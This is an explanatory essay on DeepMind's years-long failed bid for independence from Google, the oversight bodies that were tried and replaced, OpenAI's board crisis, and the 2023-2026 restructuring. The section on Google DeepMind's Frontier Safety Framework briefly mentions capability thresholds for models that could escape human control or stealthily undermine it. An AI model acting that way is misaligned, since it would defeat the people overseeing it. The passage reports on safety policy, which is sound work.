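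In April 2018 John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, left for Apple. Losing its most senior AI executive to a competitor gave Google another reason to hold on to Hassabis, although this is only an inference from the timing. Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were looking for support elsewhere. They approached Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, but nothing seems to have come of it.

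Within a year of signing a document about making the whole of DeepMind independent, Google was taking over one of its divisions. On 8 November 2018 Google announced a health-care division of its own, and five days later came the news that DeepMind Health, which Suleyman led, would become part of it. Hodson found from documents released under freedom of information law that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google's products or services, and DeepMind now had to explain why the move did not break that promise. DeepMind said that everyone had agreed on the merger, but people close to the health team told Hodson that employees were angry and that more of them planned to leave.

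### The end of the talks

In early 2019 Google was still leaving DeepMind's core research largely alone. Researchers worried instead about Ruth Porat, Alphabet's thrifty chief financial officer. Google had already put its internet-access business on hold because it would take decades to pay for itself, and people at DeepMind wondered in private whether they would be "Porated" next. Staff turnover stayed low, and Hodson could name only four notable people who had left, including the security engineer Ben Laurie, who went back to Google.

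The founding team broke up in 2019, when Suleyman went on leave. Olson reports, citing many former employees, that there had been complaints of bullying, and that he lost his management role at the end of the year after an independent legal investigation. Google then made him a vice-president in California. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography describes him as the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, though the reviewer thinks he lacked the political skill to get one.

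In December 2019 Page gave up his post and Pichai took over all of Alphabet. Page had been withdrawing for years, and in 2018 he failed to appear at a congressional hearing on election security. DeepMind's managers had still relied on him. One recalled that people used to tell them not to worry because Larry was looking after them, and that they lost their protector when he left. Brin stepped down on the same day, and Drummond left a few weeks later. Pichai was the only senior person at Google who had dealt with DeepMind from the beginning and was still in charge.

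Little is public about the bargaining between then and April 2021. The plan changed again, to a company limited by guarantee, and the lawyers kept drafting. At some point Reid Hoffman looked at the outlines and advised the founders to stop. He told them that their interests differed from Google's, and that they should not have put so much time and faith into the separation without being sure Google would agree to it. He thought the new structure was complicated, unrealistic and untried. He argued that they did not need a nonprofit to make AI safe, because they already had a good commercial vehicle in Google.

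This advice seems at odds with Mallaby's account, in which Hoffman had pledged $1 billion to help the founders leave. The two accounts may describe different years. Hoffman could have offered the money when the threat to leave might still have influenced Google, then lost faith in the project later. Olson's version also relies on people's memories of private conversations, recounted after they knew how the talks had ended.

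Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that Google had ended every plan for DeepMind to become a separate legal entity. He said that an ethics board would oversee DeepMind's work, though its members would be Google executives. While he was speaking, one engineer messaged a colleague that they had got nothing. Hassabis presented the outcome as good news. He said that staying inside Google would give DeepMind the money it needed to reach AGI, and that it would still work independently. Everyone would receive a DeepMind email address in place of a Google one.

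Many of the staff had expected Google to keep a laboratory that had cost it so much, but they had still hoped to belong to something more altruistic. They saw the email addresses as a token concession. The founders also had the embarrassing task of telling the prominent people who had agreed to serve as directors that the independent organization would not be created. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in May.

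### Did Google's ownership decide the matter?

The simplest explanation for the failure, which accounts for much of the record, is that Google owned DeepMind and the founders had no way to take it. Google could drop one plan after another without penalty, absorb the health division during the talks, and leave a signed term sheet unfulfilled. The founders could only resign, and judging by the six years of talks, they did not want to.

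As sole shareholder, Google could have refused to let DeepMind go in 2015, so ownership does not explain why it negotiated, or why it suggested the separation itself. One former senior manager's cynical explanation to Olson was that Google spent five years suffocating DeepMind, letting it grow and become more dependent while the founders waited for a deal. By the end, Olson reports, hardly anyone doubted that Google had been misleading the founders, perhaps from the start.

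Some of the facts fit this theory. DeepMind grew more expensive during the talks while Google covered its losses, and Alphabet reportedly delayed the founders' payouts from the sale. Google had a strong motive to keep Hassabis hopeful, since many researchers might have followed him out, and a non-binding term sheet could do that without committing Google to anything.

But Page probably meant what he offered, and colleagues who had never liked the idea probably found that they could let it stall. He seems to have sincerely liked the idea of an independent DeepMind, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive the founders from the outset, as is Harrison's suggestion. Such a plan would also have required Google's executives to agree with each other, but former staff describe Pichai asking for one thing and Page granting another. Staff in London would have found it hard to tell a change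 of mind from a deception.

### AI as Google's main business

Pichai has not publicly explained why he refused, so his reasons have to be inferred. When Google first reversed course, its executives told the founders that AI had become too important to the business, and that reason grew stronger afterwards. DeepMind's work was improving search, YouTube's recommendations and the voice of Google's digital assistant, and Google was trying to sell AI tools to its cloud customers. Olson describes Pichai as wanting firm control of search and advertising, and of the AI behind them, and as having little patience for Page's expensive experiments.

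DeepMind's growing usefulness to Google explains the timing of the failure better than Google's ownership does. Google became less enthusiastic about independence in the year of AlphaGo's victory. The 2017 plan to split DeepMind would have kept its useful work inside Google. The talks then failed under Pichai, once Page was no longer there to overrule him.

DeepMind's losses in 2019 came close to the price Google had paid for the company. These losses also gave Google a reason to refuse independence, because under the term sheet it would have kept paying for a laboratory it could no longer direct.

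The term sheet casts doubt on this explanation. By early 2018 AI was already central to Google's plans, yet Pichai signed it. The founders' design also gave Alphabet an exclusive licence to use DeepMind's inventions to improve search. If Google could have had the technology anyway, AI's importance was not in itself a reason to refuse DeepMind independence.

A licence would not have let Google decide what the researchers worked on. Under the founders' plan, DeepMind would have put most of its people and money into problems such as drug discovery and climate change, and Google would have had the right to use any useful results. In 2018 that may have looked acceptable, because Google also had Google Brain, which did much of the AI research that Google's products used. It would have looked worse each year as OpenAI's language models improved. This is the most convincing of the explanations, provided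 it covers the direction of the research as well as the use of the results.

### Distrust of outside directors

Google had some reason to be wary of independent overseers. Two members of DeepMind's first oversight board later backed OpenAI. In 2019 Google set up an advisory council on AI and dissolved it about a week later after a public row over one of its members. It also closed the panel that had reviewed DeepMind's health work because, according to Olson, it did not want outsiders constantly looking for faults. An ethics board with legal powers could have done Google far more damage than the council or the panel, and Olson writes that by 2021 the company refused to discuss one.

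The final settlement fits this account. Google agreed to a board to oversee DeepMind's work, so it did not object to oversight itself, but it chose the members from its own management. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* also describes a board mostly of senior Google executives.

But this came too late to explain the whole failure. After OpenAI appeared in December 2015, Google still discussed giving DeepMind three independent directors, and later six independent trustees whose names and decisions would be public. The two bodies that Google closed in 2019 cannot have caused the objections of November 2016 or the redlined draft of June 2017. They probably hardened a position that Google had reached for other reasons.

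Google's executives had doubts, and Hassabis seemed to develop his own. DeepMind's work with London hospitals became a scandal when newspapers reported that a Google company had access to the records of 1.6 million patients. Hassabis was horrified by the coverage, which he felt had spoiled the reputation AlphaGo had won. Afterwards he seemed to doubt whether independent ethics boards were practical at all, including the one he and Suleyman were asking Google to accept.

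### What the founders wanted

Hassabis and Suleyman had never quite agreed on what the new structure was for. The founders used to meet every few weeks in a London bar, where they often discussed how to keep a very powerful system under control. Hassabis saw this largely as a scientific problem. When DeepMind came close to AGI, he would stop improving its models and bring in the best minds in the world, such as the mathematician Terence Tao, to examine them in detail. Suleyman thought this put too much trust in numbers and theory. He believed AI would be safe only if people governed it, and he liked to experiment with boards and panels.

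Given how Hassabis thought, independence was useful mainly because it would let the scientists decide when to stop. He could do without a new legal structure if Google left the research alone and paid for the computers. Suleyman needed the legal structure because the board was his safeguard. So the two men could ask for the same thing in 2017 but differ over how much it mattered when they didn't get it.

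Suleyman then changed his mind. Someone who knew his thinking told Olson that, after moving to Google, he was more comfortable with Google controlling AGI than with leaving it to Hassabis, himself and a few trusted colleagues. Six trustees were a very small group to hold so much power, while thousands of shareholders and employees can influence a listed company. He pointed to the protests that had made Google give up its Pentagon contract. But DeepMind's researchers had concluded from the same affair that Google might put their work to military use unless somebody stopped it.

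His argument has some force, but it is weaker than it seems. Page and Brin held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so the other shareholders could not have outvoted them, and employees can protest only if they find out in time what their employer is doing. The argument was also convenient for a new vice-president of Google.

These differences help explain how the talks ended. By 2020 the strongest advocate of an independent board had left DeepMind and no longer believed in the idea, while Hassabis had doubts about such boards and, by all accounts, disliked open quarrels with his superiors. Neither man resigned in protest. But the differences do not explain how the talks went wrong, because at Aviemore the founders were united enough to announce a common plan to their whole staff, and Google had already gone back on one deal by then. A more determined pair might have carried out the threat to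 leave, but nothing suggests they would have persuaded Pichai to sign a binding contract.

### What the talks cost DeepMind

Hassabis and Suleyman spent hundreds of hours on the separation, and other work suffered. The clearest example is ethics research, which they said they cared about most. They were asking Google for the right to decide how the world should use AGI, but they had hired very few people to study that question. DeepMind's leaders had told *Wired* that their small ethics team would grow to 25 people within a year. It reached only about fifteen, and a former manager told Olson that this was because the leadership was too absorbed in getting away from Google. At a time when the laboratory employed nearly a thousand people, fewer than a dozen worked on ethics, and only two of them had doctorates and did academic research on the subject. One employee objected that two people could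 hardly count as an ethics team.

In June 2017, the month of the Aviemore announcement, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Mallaby suggests that Project Mario did greater harm by distracting Hassabis, who might otherwise have seen the transformer's importance sooner. OpenAI did see it and built its GPT models on the design, while DeepMind largely neglected language. When Suleyman arrived at Google, he joined the engineers working on LaMDA, a Google language model.

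The suggestion is plausible, but Hassabis might have neglected language models even without the talks, for at least two other reasons. DeepMind had built its whole approach on games and simulated worlds, where a program improves by trial and error against a clear score, and its teams competed on an internal leaderboard to master them. This had worked so often that its researchers had little reason to turn to predicting text from the internet. Olson adds that the hospital scandal had made Hassabis wary of training AI on large, messy collections of real-world data, particularly in a company owned by Google.

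Google's executives spent far less time on the negotiations, but they missed the same opportunity. Their own researchers had invented the transformer, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, used it to build a chatbot called Meena. Olson estimates that Google could have released a decent version of ChatGPT two years before OpenAI did, but it was too worried about harming its business to let the public try Meena.

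## Oversight bodies that were tried, and what replaced them

After the board's only meeting, at SpaceX in 2015, DeepMind and Google asked outsiders to review their work twice more. DeepMind created a panel for its health unit in 2016, and Google created an advisory council for the whole company in 2019. Google had closed both by the time it settled on an internal ethics board in April 2021.

### The health panel

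DeepMind Health had a panel of nine unpaid reviewers from the start. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired it. The others included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and the technology investor Eileen Burbidge.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had unusually good access. According to its second annual report (2018), members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could hire any expert they liked at DeepMind's expense. DeepMind initially required only that they publish a report every year, but later asked for five working days' notice of anything else they planned to publish. The director of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should copy the arrangement.

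Nothing in the report suggests that the panel could stop a project or cancel a contract. Under rules agreed by 2018, reviewers would serve one-year terms, usually no more than three, and Suleyman, DeepMind's head of Applied AI, made the final decision on new members. His division included the health unit.

Even so, the panel got results by publishing. Its 2017 security audit found minor weaknesses, which DeepMind Health dealt with. The unit put new hospital contracts on its website after the panel asked for openness. It also agreed to let the panel judge it every year against twelve principles the reviewers had written.

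The panel had much less success with its questions about Google. In June 2018 it asked what would happen if Alphabet ordered DeepMind Health to break a promise, or if a new chief executive dropped the present managers' commitments. The law would still apply, but many of the unit's promises went further than the law required. The panel urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet and to find ways to make its commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

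The reviewers also questioned the unit's promise to keep patients' data apart from Google's services, because a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. They thought the cloud was secure but wanted DeepMind to explain in plain language what the promise meant.

Five months later, Google announced it was taking over the unit. The reviewers had identified the weak point in the arrangement, but their advice made no difference. Google then closed the panel, which existed to oversee that part of DeepMind. Once the unit had left, DeepMind could not have kept the panel going.

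### The council that never met

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. According to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, Google wanted the council's eight members to advise on hard ethical questions about products such as facial recognition. Adams, in *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*, reports that they were to meet four times that year and make recommendations. They would have had no power to block anything. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, so it is unknown how much confidential material the members would have seen.

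People objected to some of the members Google chose for its AI ethics council. One invitee declined within a week. Google employees petitioned against another, Kay Coles James, the head of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) mentions controversy over two members. The second was probably Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, but most of the anger was about James. In an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google said that the council could not work "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

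### The ethics board of 2021

Much less is known about this board. Its members were mostly senior Google executives, who could presumably see whatever they asked for. Neither company seems to have published its rules, its decisions or the date it stopped meeting, if it did.

The board may have been stronger than the health panel in one respect, since a senior executive can often stop a project and none of the health reviewers could. But that authority comes from the executive's job, which also includes responsibility for Google's revenue and a duty to carry out Pichai's decisions. The board could therefore have caught a mistake that Google's leaders wanted to avoid, but it was badly placed to stop something they wanted to do, which was the case the founders had worried about.

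### The councils that exist now

By 2026, Google's documents described four internal bodies with some responsibility for AI safety. The details in the table come from Google's *Progress Report* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, and predate a reorganisation in August and September 2026.

| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it considers | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
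| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice-president for responsibility, share the chair | Whether research, projects and partnerships fit Google's AI Principles | Advises |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | Extreme risks from future AGI | Recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | A forum within Google DeepMind | New models before release | Approves releases |
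| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Long-term benefits and risks of AGI | Makes recommendations to Alphabet's board and management |

The AGI Futures Council is the closest in subject to the board the founders wanted, but its members are Alphabet managers and directors, and it can only make recommendations. The power to halt a release belongs to the Launch Review forum, which can presumably refuse approval. Google does not explain whether anyone can overrule a refusal. The forum does, however, rank below Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August 2026 and reports to Pichai.

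Hassabis is no longer part of that chain. He gave up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. If AGI comes close, he can advise Kavukcuoglu to stop improving the models, but he can't make that decision himself.

Google is also moving the people who do much of the checking. In 2024 it transferred its Responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, saying in *Building for our AI future* that they should be "closer to where the models are built". In 2026 DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave Google DeepMind in early September for global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become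 less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models.

A team outside the laboratory does not answer to the people whose models it criticises, which is an argument for the move. But global affairs is an odd place to seek independence, because its job is to persuade governments of Google's case. And if Google was right in 2024 that these teams work better close to the models, they will work less well after the move.

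### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the closest thing to a written rule on when Google must hold back a model. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, covers models that could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, mount serious cyberattacks, or manipulate people on a large scale. It also covers models that could greatly speed up AI research or escape human control.

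For most of these dangers, the framework sets a "critical capability level", the minimum capability at which a model could create a risk of severe harm. One such level is the ability to do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. The framework also sets lower "tracked" levels for less severe harm, including one for models stealthy enough that Google can't rule out that they would undermine human control.

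Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it comes to each critical level. If it reaches one, they add safeguards and write a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The same applies to some uses inside Google, such as letting a model with dangerous research abilities automate AI research.

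That is a real hurdle, but the framework does not name the governance function, which may be the Launch Review forum. It also sets no number for acceptable risk, and Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

When judging the risk of misuse, staff may also consider what competitors have released. If another company's model is just as dangerous and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's adds less to the total danger. This reasoning is sensible for any single release, but if every laboratory follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

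The rules are also looser for development than for release. To keep developing a model that has reached a critical level, Google needs to judge that the model is adequately secured against theft, but it does not need to show that the model would be safe to use. So nothing in the framework corresponds to Hassabis's old idea of pausing work on the models while outside scientists examined them.

Google can change these rules by itself. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and unnamed "corporate governance bodies" look at the new version. Google DeepMind lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable because the technology changes so fast, and some revisions have made the rules stricter. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and stronger security in the latest version, but called its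 governance section thin and found little accountability to anyone outside the company.

Outsiders still see some of Google's work. The UK AI Security Institute and evaluators at Apollo Research had early access to Gemini 3. Their position is roughly that of the old health panel. They can report what they find, but they lack the panel's freedom to look at whatever it chose.

### Do outsiders misuse their seats?

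In his biography, Mallaby concludes from Musk's and Hoffman's support for OpenAI that outsiders important enough to oversee AGI have plans of their own and will use their seats on an oversight body to advance them. Google's leaders seem to have reached a similar view by 2021.

The worry is reasonable, because most people who understand advanced AI well enough to oversee it have invested in it, work for a competitor or campaign about it. People with no such interests often lack the expertise.

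But the health panel is evidence against it. Its members had wide access and no duty of confidentiality, which would have made misuse easy. They criticised DeepMind but also defended it, reporting that they had seen no plan to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, and did not believe the unit had a hidden profit motive. Huppert stepped down as chair in 2018 because of a term limit the panel had set for itself.

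DeepMind had asked for criticism, too. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, said they had picked people "who could be angry and critical". A year later King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, wrote that the panel's challenges "make us better". Companies say such things in public whether or not they mean them. Still, if DeepMind wanted frank critics, the panel's criticism suggests it got them. But that doesn't show how the same people would have behaved with control of AGI at stake, when the temptation would have been far greater.

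The 2019 council does not support Mallaby's argument, because its members never had a chance to misuse anything. Google's own employees brought it down, mainly over one appointment. A company could fairly conclude that outside councils are embarrassing and that choosing their members is political, which is different from concluding that the members cannot be trusted.

The case against outsiders therefore rests mostly on one afternoon meeting at SpaceX, held by a board that included a man who had tried to buy DeepMind. DeepMind could have barred anyone with a competing interest from the board and asked members not to fund a rival for some years after leaving. Such rules are hard to enforce and would have shrunk the pool of experts, but they address conflicts of interest more directly than giving the seats to Google executives, who have their own.

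Hassabis has since returned to the idea of outside review. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* discusses his 2026 proposal for a standards body that would see the leading laboratories' models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Eli Tyre, a critic quoted there, asks whether a company could escape review by keeping a model in-house and using it to build better ones. The proposal at least avoids DeepMind's earlier difficulty of finding a few trustworthy people to oversee a single company.

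### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the company that built its models, and no shareholder could dismiss the directors. DeepMind's founders never got a board with that much power. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

The OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman had to take him back within five days. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, also signed. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, and many employees were waiting for a share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat, though he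 ran a company with its own chatbot service and so fits the theory of the self-interested outsider better than the others.

This was an imperfect test of a safety board, because the directors dismissed a person and did not try to block a model. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, and that a breakdown of trust, not a concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. But the episode suggests that legal control gives a board little power when the staff and the main supplier both side with management. An independent DeepMind would have had the same weakness, although its researchers might have had less reason to revolt if they had owned no shares in it.

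In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company in exchange for its old claim to any profits above a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft held about 27%.

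The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can still halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and ignore the shareholders' financial interests. However, everyone on the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee, also joined the company's board, so the directors mostly oversee themselves.

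On paper, OpenAI's oversight is stronger than Google's. OpenAI made these commitments to two state attorneys general, who can take action if it breaks them, whereas Google's Launch Review forum is part of the unit whose models it approves. But Kolter's committee would need OpenAI's employees and investors to accept an unwelcome decision, and in 2023 they did not accept the board's decision to fire Sam Altman.

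## The 2023 merger and the shift of control to Google's headquarters

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen months after Hassabis told his staff that the talks with Google were over. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. People might soon ask a chatbot the questions they had been typing into Google's search engine, and search advertising paid for most of what the company did. Pichai upended existing plans so that Google could work faster on AI. According to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*, he also called Page and Brin, who had left their executive posts three years earlier, into several strategy meetings.

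Hassabis was just as alarmed. When Mallaby proposed writing his biography that week, Hassabis replied that OpenAI had "parked the tanks in my front yard", according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby.

Google responded by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. The merger put Hassabis in charge of far more of Google's AI than before, and Google later added its chatbot and developer tools to his responsibilities. But the merger also made his laboratory part of Google's management, and by August 2026 a senior vice president in California was running it.

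### Two laboratories with their own language models

Google already employed many people who could build a rival to ChatGPT, but they worked in two organisations with no shared boss below Pichai. Brain belonged to Google Research, which Jeff Dean, one of Google's earliest engineers, led from California. Introducing a 2023 interview with Hassabis for The Verge, Patel described DeepMind as a separate company inside Alphabet. People at Google tended to think of DeepMind as a place for ideas that might never be used in Google's products.

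DeepMind started late on language models, but by 2022 it had built the large models Gopher and Chinchilla and a chatbot called Sparrow. Cronica IA's *A Story of Fall and Rise* lists all three as examples of how independently the laboratory worked. Google's own researchers had LaMDA, the model behind the Bard chatbot that Google hurried out in early 2023. Training such a model uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis later said that Google lacked the computing power for two such projects at the frontier.

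The two laboratories also had very different managers. A former senior engineer quoted in the newsletter 94040's *Google* recalled that Dean "let people do their thing", while DeepMind under Hassabis "felt like an army".

Alphabet had started to treat DeepMind as part of its main business before it announced the merger. In February 2023, it told investors that it would move DeepMind's costs from "Other Bets" to its corporate costs because other Alphabet businesses were now using the technology (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Although Alphabet had listed DeepMind as a bet in its accounts, the founders never won the separate status and mixed board they had hoped would come with being one. The accounting change took away no power that DeepMind had held, but it was an early sign of the merger two months later.

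### The announcements of 20 April 2023

In *Google DeepMind*, a message to employees on 20 April 2023, Pichai and Hassabis said that Brain would leave Google Research and join DeepMind in a new unit. Hassabis became the unit's chief executive, responsible for Google's most capable general AI systems. Pichai expected its research to power the next generation of Google's products.

Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both the new unit and what remained of Google Research. He would also lead Google's most important technical projects in AI, starting with what became Gemini, a series of large multimodal models, which can handle images or sound as well as text. Dean reported to Pichai, so one of the leaders of the new unit's first big project did not report to the unit's chief executive.

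Pichai called Dean's role "elevated", but two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions are probably accurate. Dean had a grander title and direct access to Pichai, but Hassabis gained more from the exchange because he had the researchers. A chief scientist without a large staff depends on other managers to supply people.

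Hassabis (2023) named the next level of leadership in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, would report to Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Hassabis's longest-serving colleagues, who had joined DeepMind in 2012 and started its deep learning team. Eli Collins joined the leadership team as vice president of product, so a product executive now helped run the laboratory. Most of DeepMind's researchers had previously been able to ignore products.

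Hassabis also announced a Scientific Board, led by Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the unit's research progress and direction. Hassabis, Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani and Legg would choose its members from the teams involved. The board was a sensible way to get two groups of researchers to agree on priorities, but it had little in common with the boards the founders had spent six years requesting, because its members came from inside the company and it oversaw only research. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the ethics board of Google executives that Hassabis had described to staff two years earlier.

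The rest of Google Research went to James Manyika, a senior vice president who already ran Google's work on technology and society. He took over research on quantum computing, privacy, algorithms, health, and climate. He also took over the responsible AI researchers, so for the first year many of the people who studied AI's harms worked outside the unit that built the models.

The merger changed the laboratories' management but not their ownership. Google already owned DeepMind, so Pichai could combine the laboratories with a memo and a staff meeting the next day. If the founders had won their nine-seat board, he would presumably have needed five votes. He might well have got them, because Hassabis supported the merger and had spent months coordinating the work with Pichai, Dean and Manyika. The board would have mattered more if Hassabis had objected.

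### Strike teams

DeepMind and Brain were eight time zones apart, and many people expected the merger to fail. Mallaby thinks it succeeded largely because Hassabis introduced strike teams, a way of working he had learned in the games industry. DeepMind had used it to build AlphaGo and AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes.

Researchers at DeepMind usually followed their own ideas. The leaders chose when to suspend this open-ended work and move everyone involved onto a single project with a defined goal, such as beating a Go champion. Everyone then worked in one shared codebase, so each group could immediately use the others' improvements. For Gemini, people who had been building competing models in London and California had to build the same one.

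Mallaby says that Brain had no equivalent, which fits the former engineer's memory of Dean's relaxed management. The engineer said that "purpose was back" after the merger, and seems to have welcomed the change.

The explanation is believable, though it flatters Hassabis, who was Mallaby's main source. ChatGPT had also given the two groups a common rival and a good reason to cooperate. Mallaby himself gives much of the credit to Pichai, who agreed to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing and left Hassabis free to concentrate on the science. A strike team would have been much less useful without that computing power.

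A strike team also takes many decisions away from individual researchers, because whoever chooses its goal and when to form the team decides what hundreds of people will study. At the old DeepMind, Hassabis made that choice, and the projects ended. DeepMind retired AlphaGo after it beat Ke Jie in 2017, and the researchers who worked on it could return to other questions. Gemini has no comparable end point, because each model needs a successor and competitors keep releasing their own. Google's products also depend on Gemini, so Pichai has a strong interest in what the team does next.

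### Google moves its chatbot into the laboratory

For the next two years, Google kept adding to Hassabis's responsibilities. In April 2024 it moved the remaining Google Research teams that built large models into Google DeepMind. Google said this would put the work that used the most computing power in one place and give each product division a single point of contact for models. Google Research kept its work on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science.

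The Gemini app, the successor to Bard, still belonged to Knowledge & Information, the division that ran search and advertising. On 17 October 2024, Pichai announced in *The AI opportunity* (2024) that the app's team, under Sissie Hsiao, would join Google DeepMind and report to Hassabis. He expected new models to reach the app faster. He also wanted to improve post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers people. The complaints and habits of real users are very useful for this stage.

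Hassabis seems to have wanted this. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, writes that Hassabis demanded and got more control after an embarrassment in 2024, when Gemini generated historically absurd pictures of people. Constantin does not link that demand to the October transfer, but the timing fits. If the public blamed Hassabis for Gemini's mistakes, he had good reason to want authority over it.

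Google's tools for outside programmers then moved to Google DeepMind as well. On 9 January 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models, announced that his team was joining the laboratory, as Neowin reported. The team behind the Gemini API, which lets other companies build the models into their own software, moved too. AI Engineer's summary of a talk Kilpatrick gave later that year describes Google DeepMind as a laboratory that now did the research, built the models and delivered them to customers.

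Hassabis now ran both DeepMind's research and its applied work, which Pichai's 2017 plan would have separated. Search and advertising stayed in Knowledge & Information under Nick Fox, a senior vice president. The two divisions therefore had to agree on how to put Gemini into search, and if they could not, Pichai would decide.

### Kavukcuoglu's two bosses

In April 2025 Google put Josh Woodward, the head of its experimental products group, in charge of the Gemini app. On 11 June 2025 Pichai made a more important appointment, naming Kavukcuoglu Google's first chief AI architect. Babu and Cai (2025), in *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, reported that he would speed up the use of Google's models in its products and report directly to Pichai as a senior vice president. He remained Google DeepMind's chief technology officer and still reported to Hassabis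 in that role. He would move from London to California.

Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, presents the post as formalizing work Kavukcuoglu was already doing. For months he had been telling product teams what the models would soon be able to do so they could plan ahead. Even so, the appointment changed the balance between London and California. Pichai would normally have dealt with the laboratory through Hassabis until then. From June 2025, Pichai had a direct subordinate inside the laboratory who knew the models in detail and worked at Google's headquarters in Mountain View.

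By January 2026 Hassabis and Pichai were speaking almost every day. Hassabis described the same habit on the 20VC podcast that spring, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. In the 2010s he had escaped Pichai's requests by going to Page. These conversations probably meant both that Hassabis now had great influence over Google's strategy and that Pichai was supervising the laboratory closely.

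Brin, still one of Alphabet's two controlling shareholders, also had influence. He had returned to the office in 2023, at first for three or four days a week. At a meeting of hundreds of employees in April 2026, he urged Google DeepMind to move faster, a person familiar with his remarks told CTech. An engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) called Brin "incredibly hands-on" but reported never seeing Hassabis walk around the area where people worked on Gemini. Google's spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, visited Mountain View regularly and worked across both time zones.

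### August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president of Google DeepMind, and Pichai and Hassabis told staff that he would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai and that nobody would succeed Hassabis as chief executive.

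| Group or person | Answered to before the merger | Answered to in mid-2025 | Answered to from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's researchers | Hassabis, in a separate Alphabet company | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu |
| Brain's researchers | Dean, in Google Research | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu |
| Gemini app and developer teams | Other parts of Google | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu |
| Kavukcuoglu | Hassabis | Hassabis and Pichai | Pichai |

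The missing title, "senior vice president," matters because Google gives it to the heads of its large divisions, including Fox at search and advertising. On paper, Google DeepMind now had the same kind of leader as those divisions.

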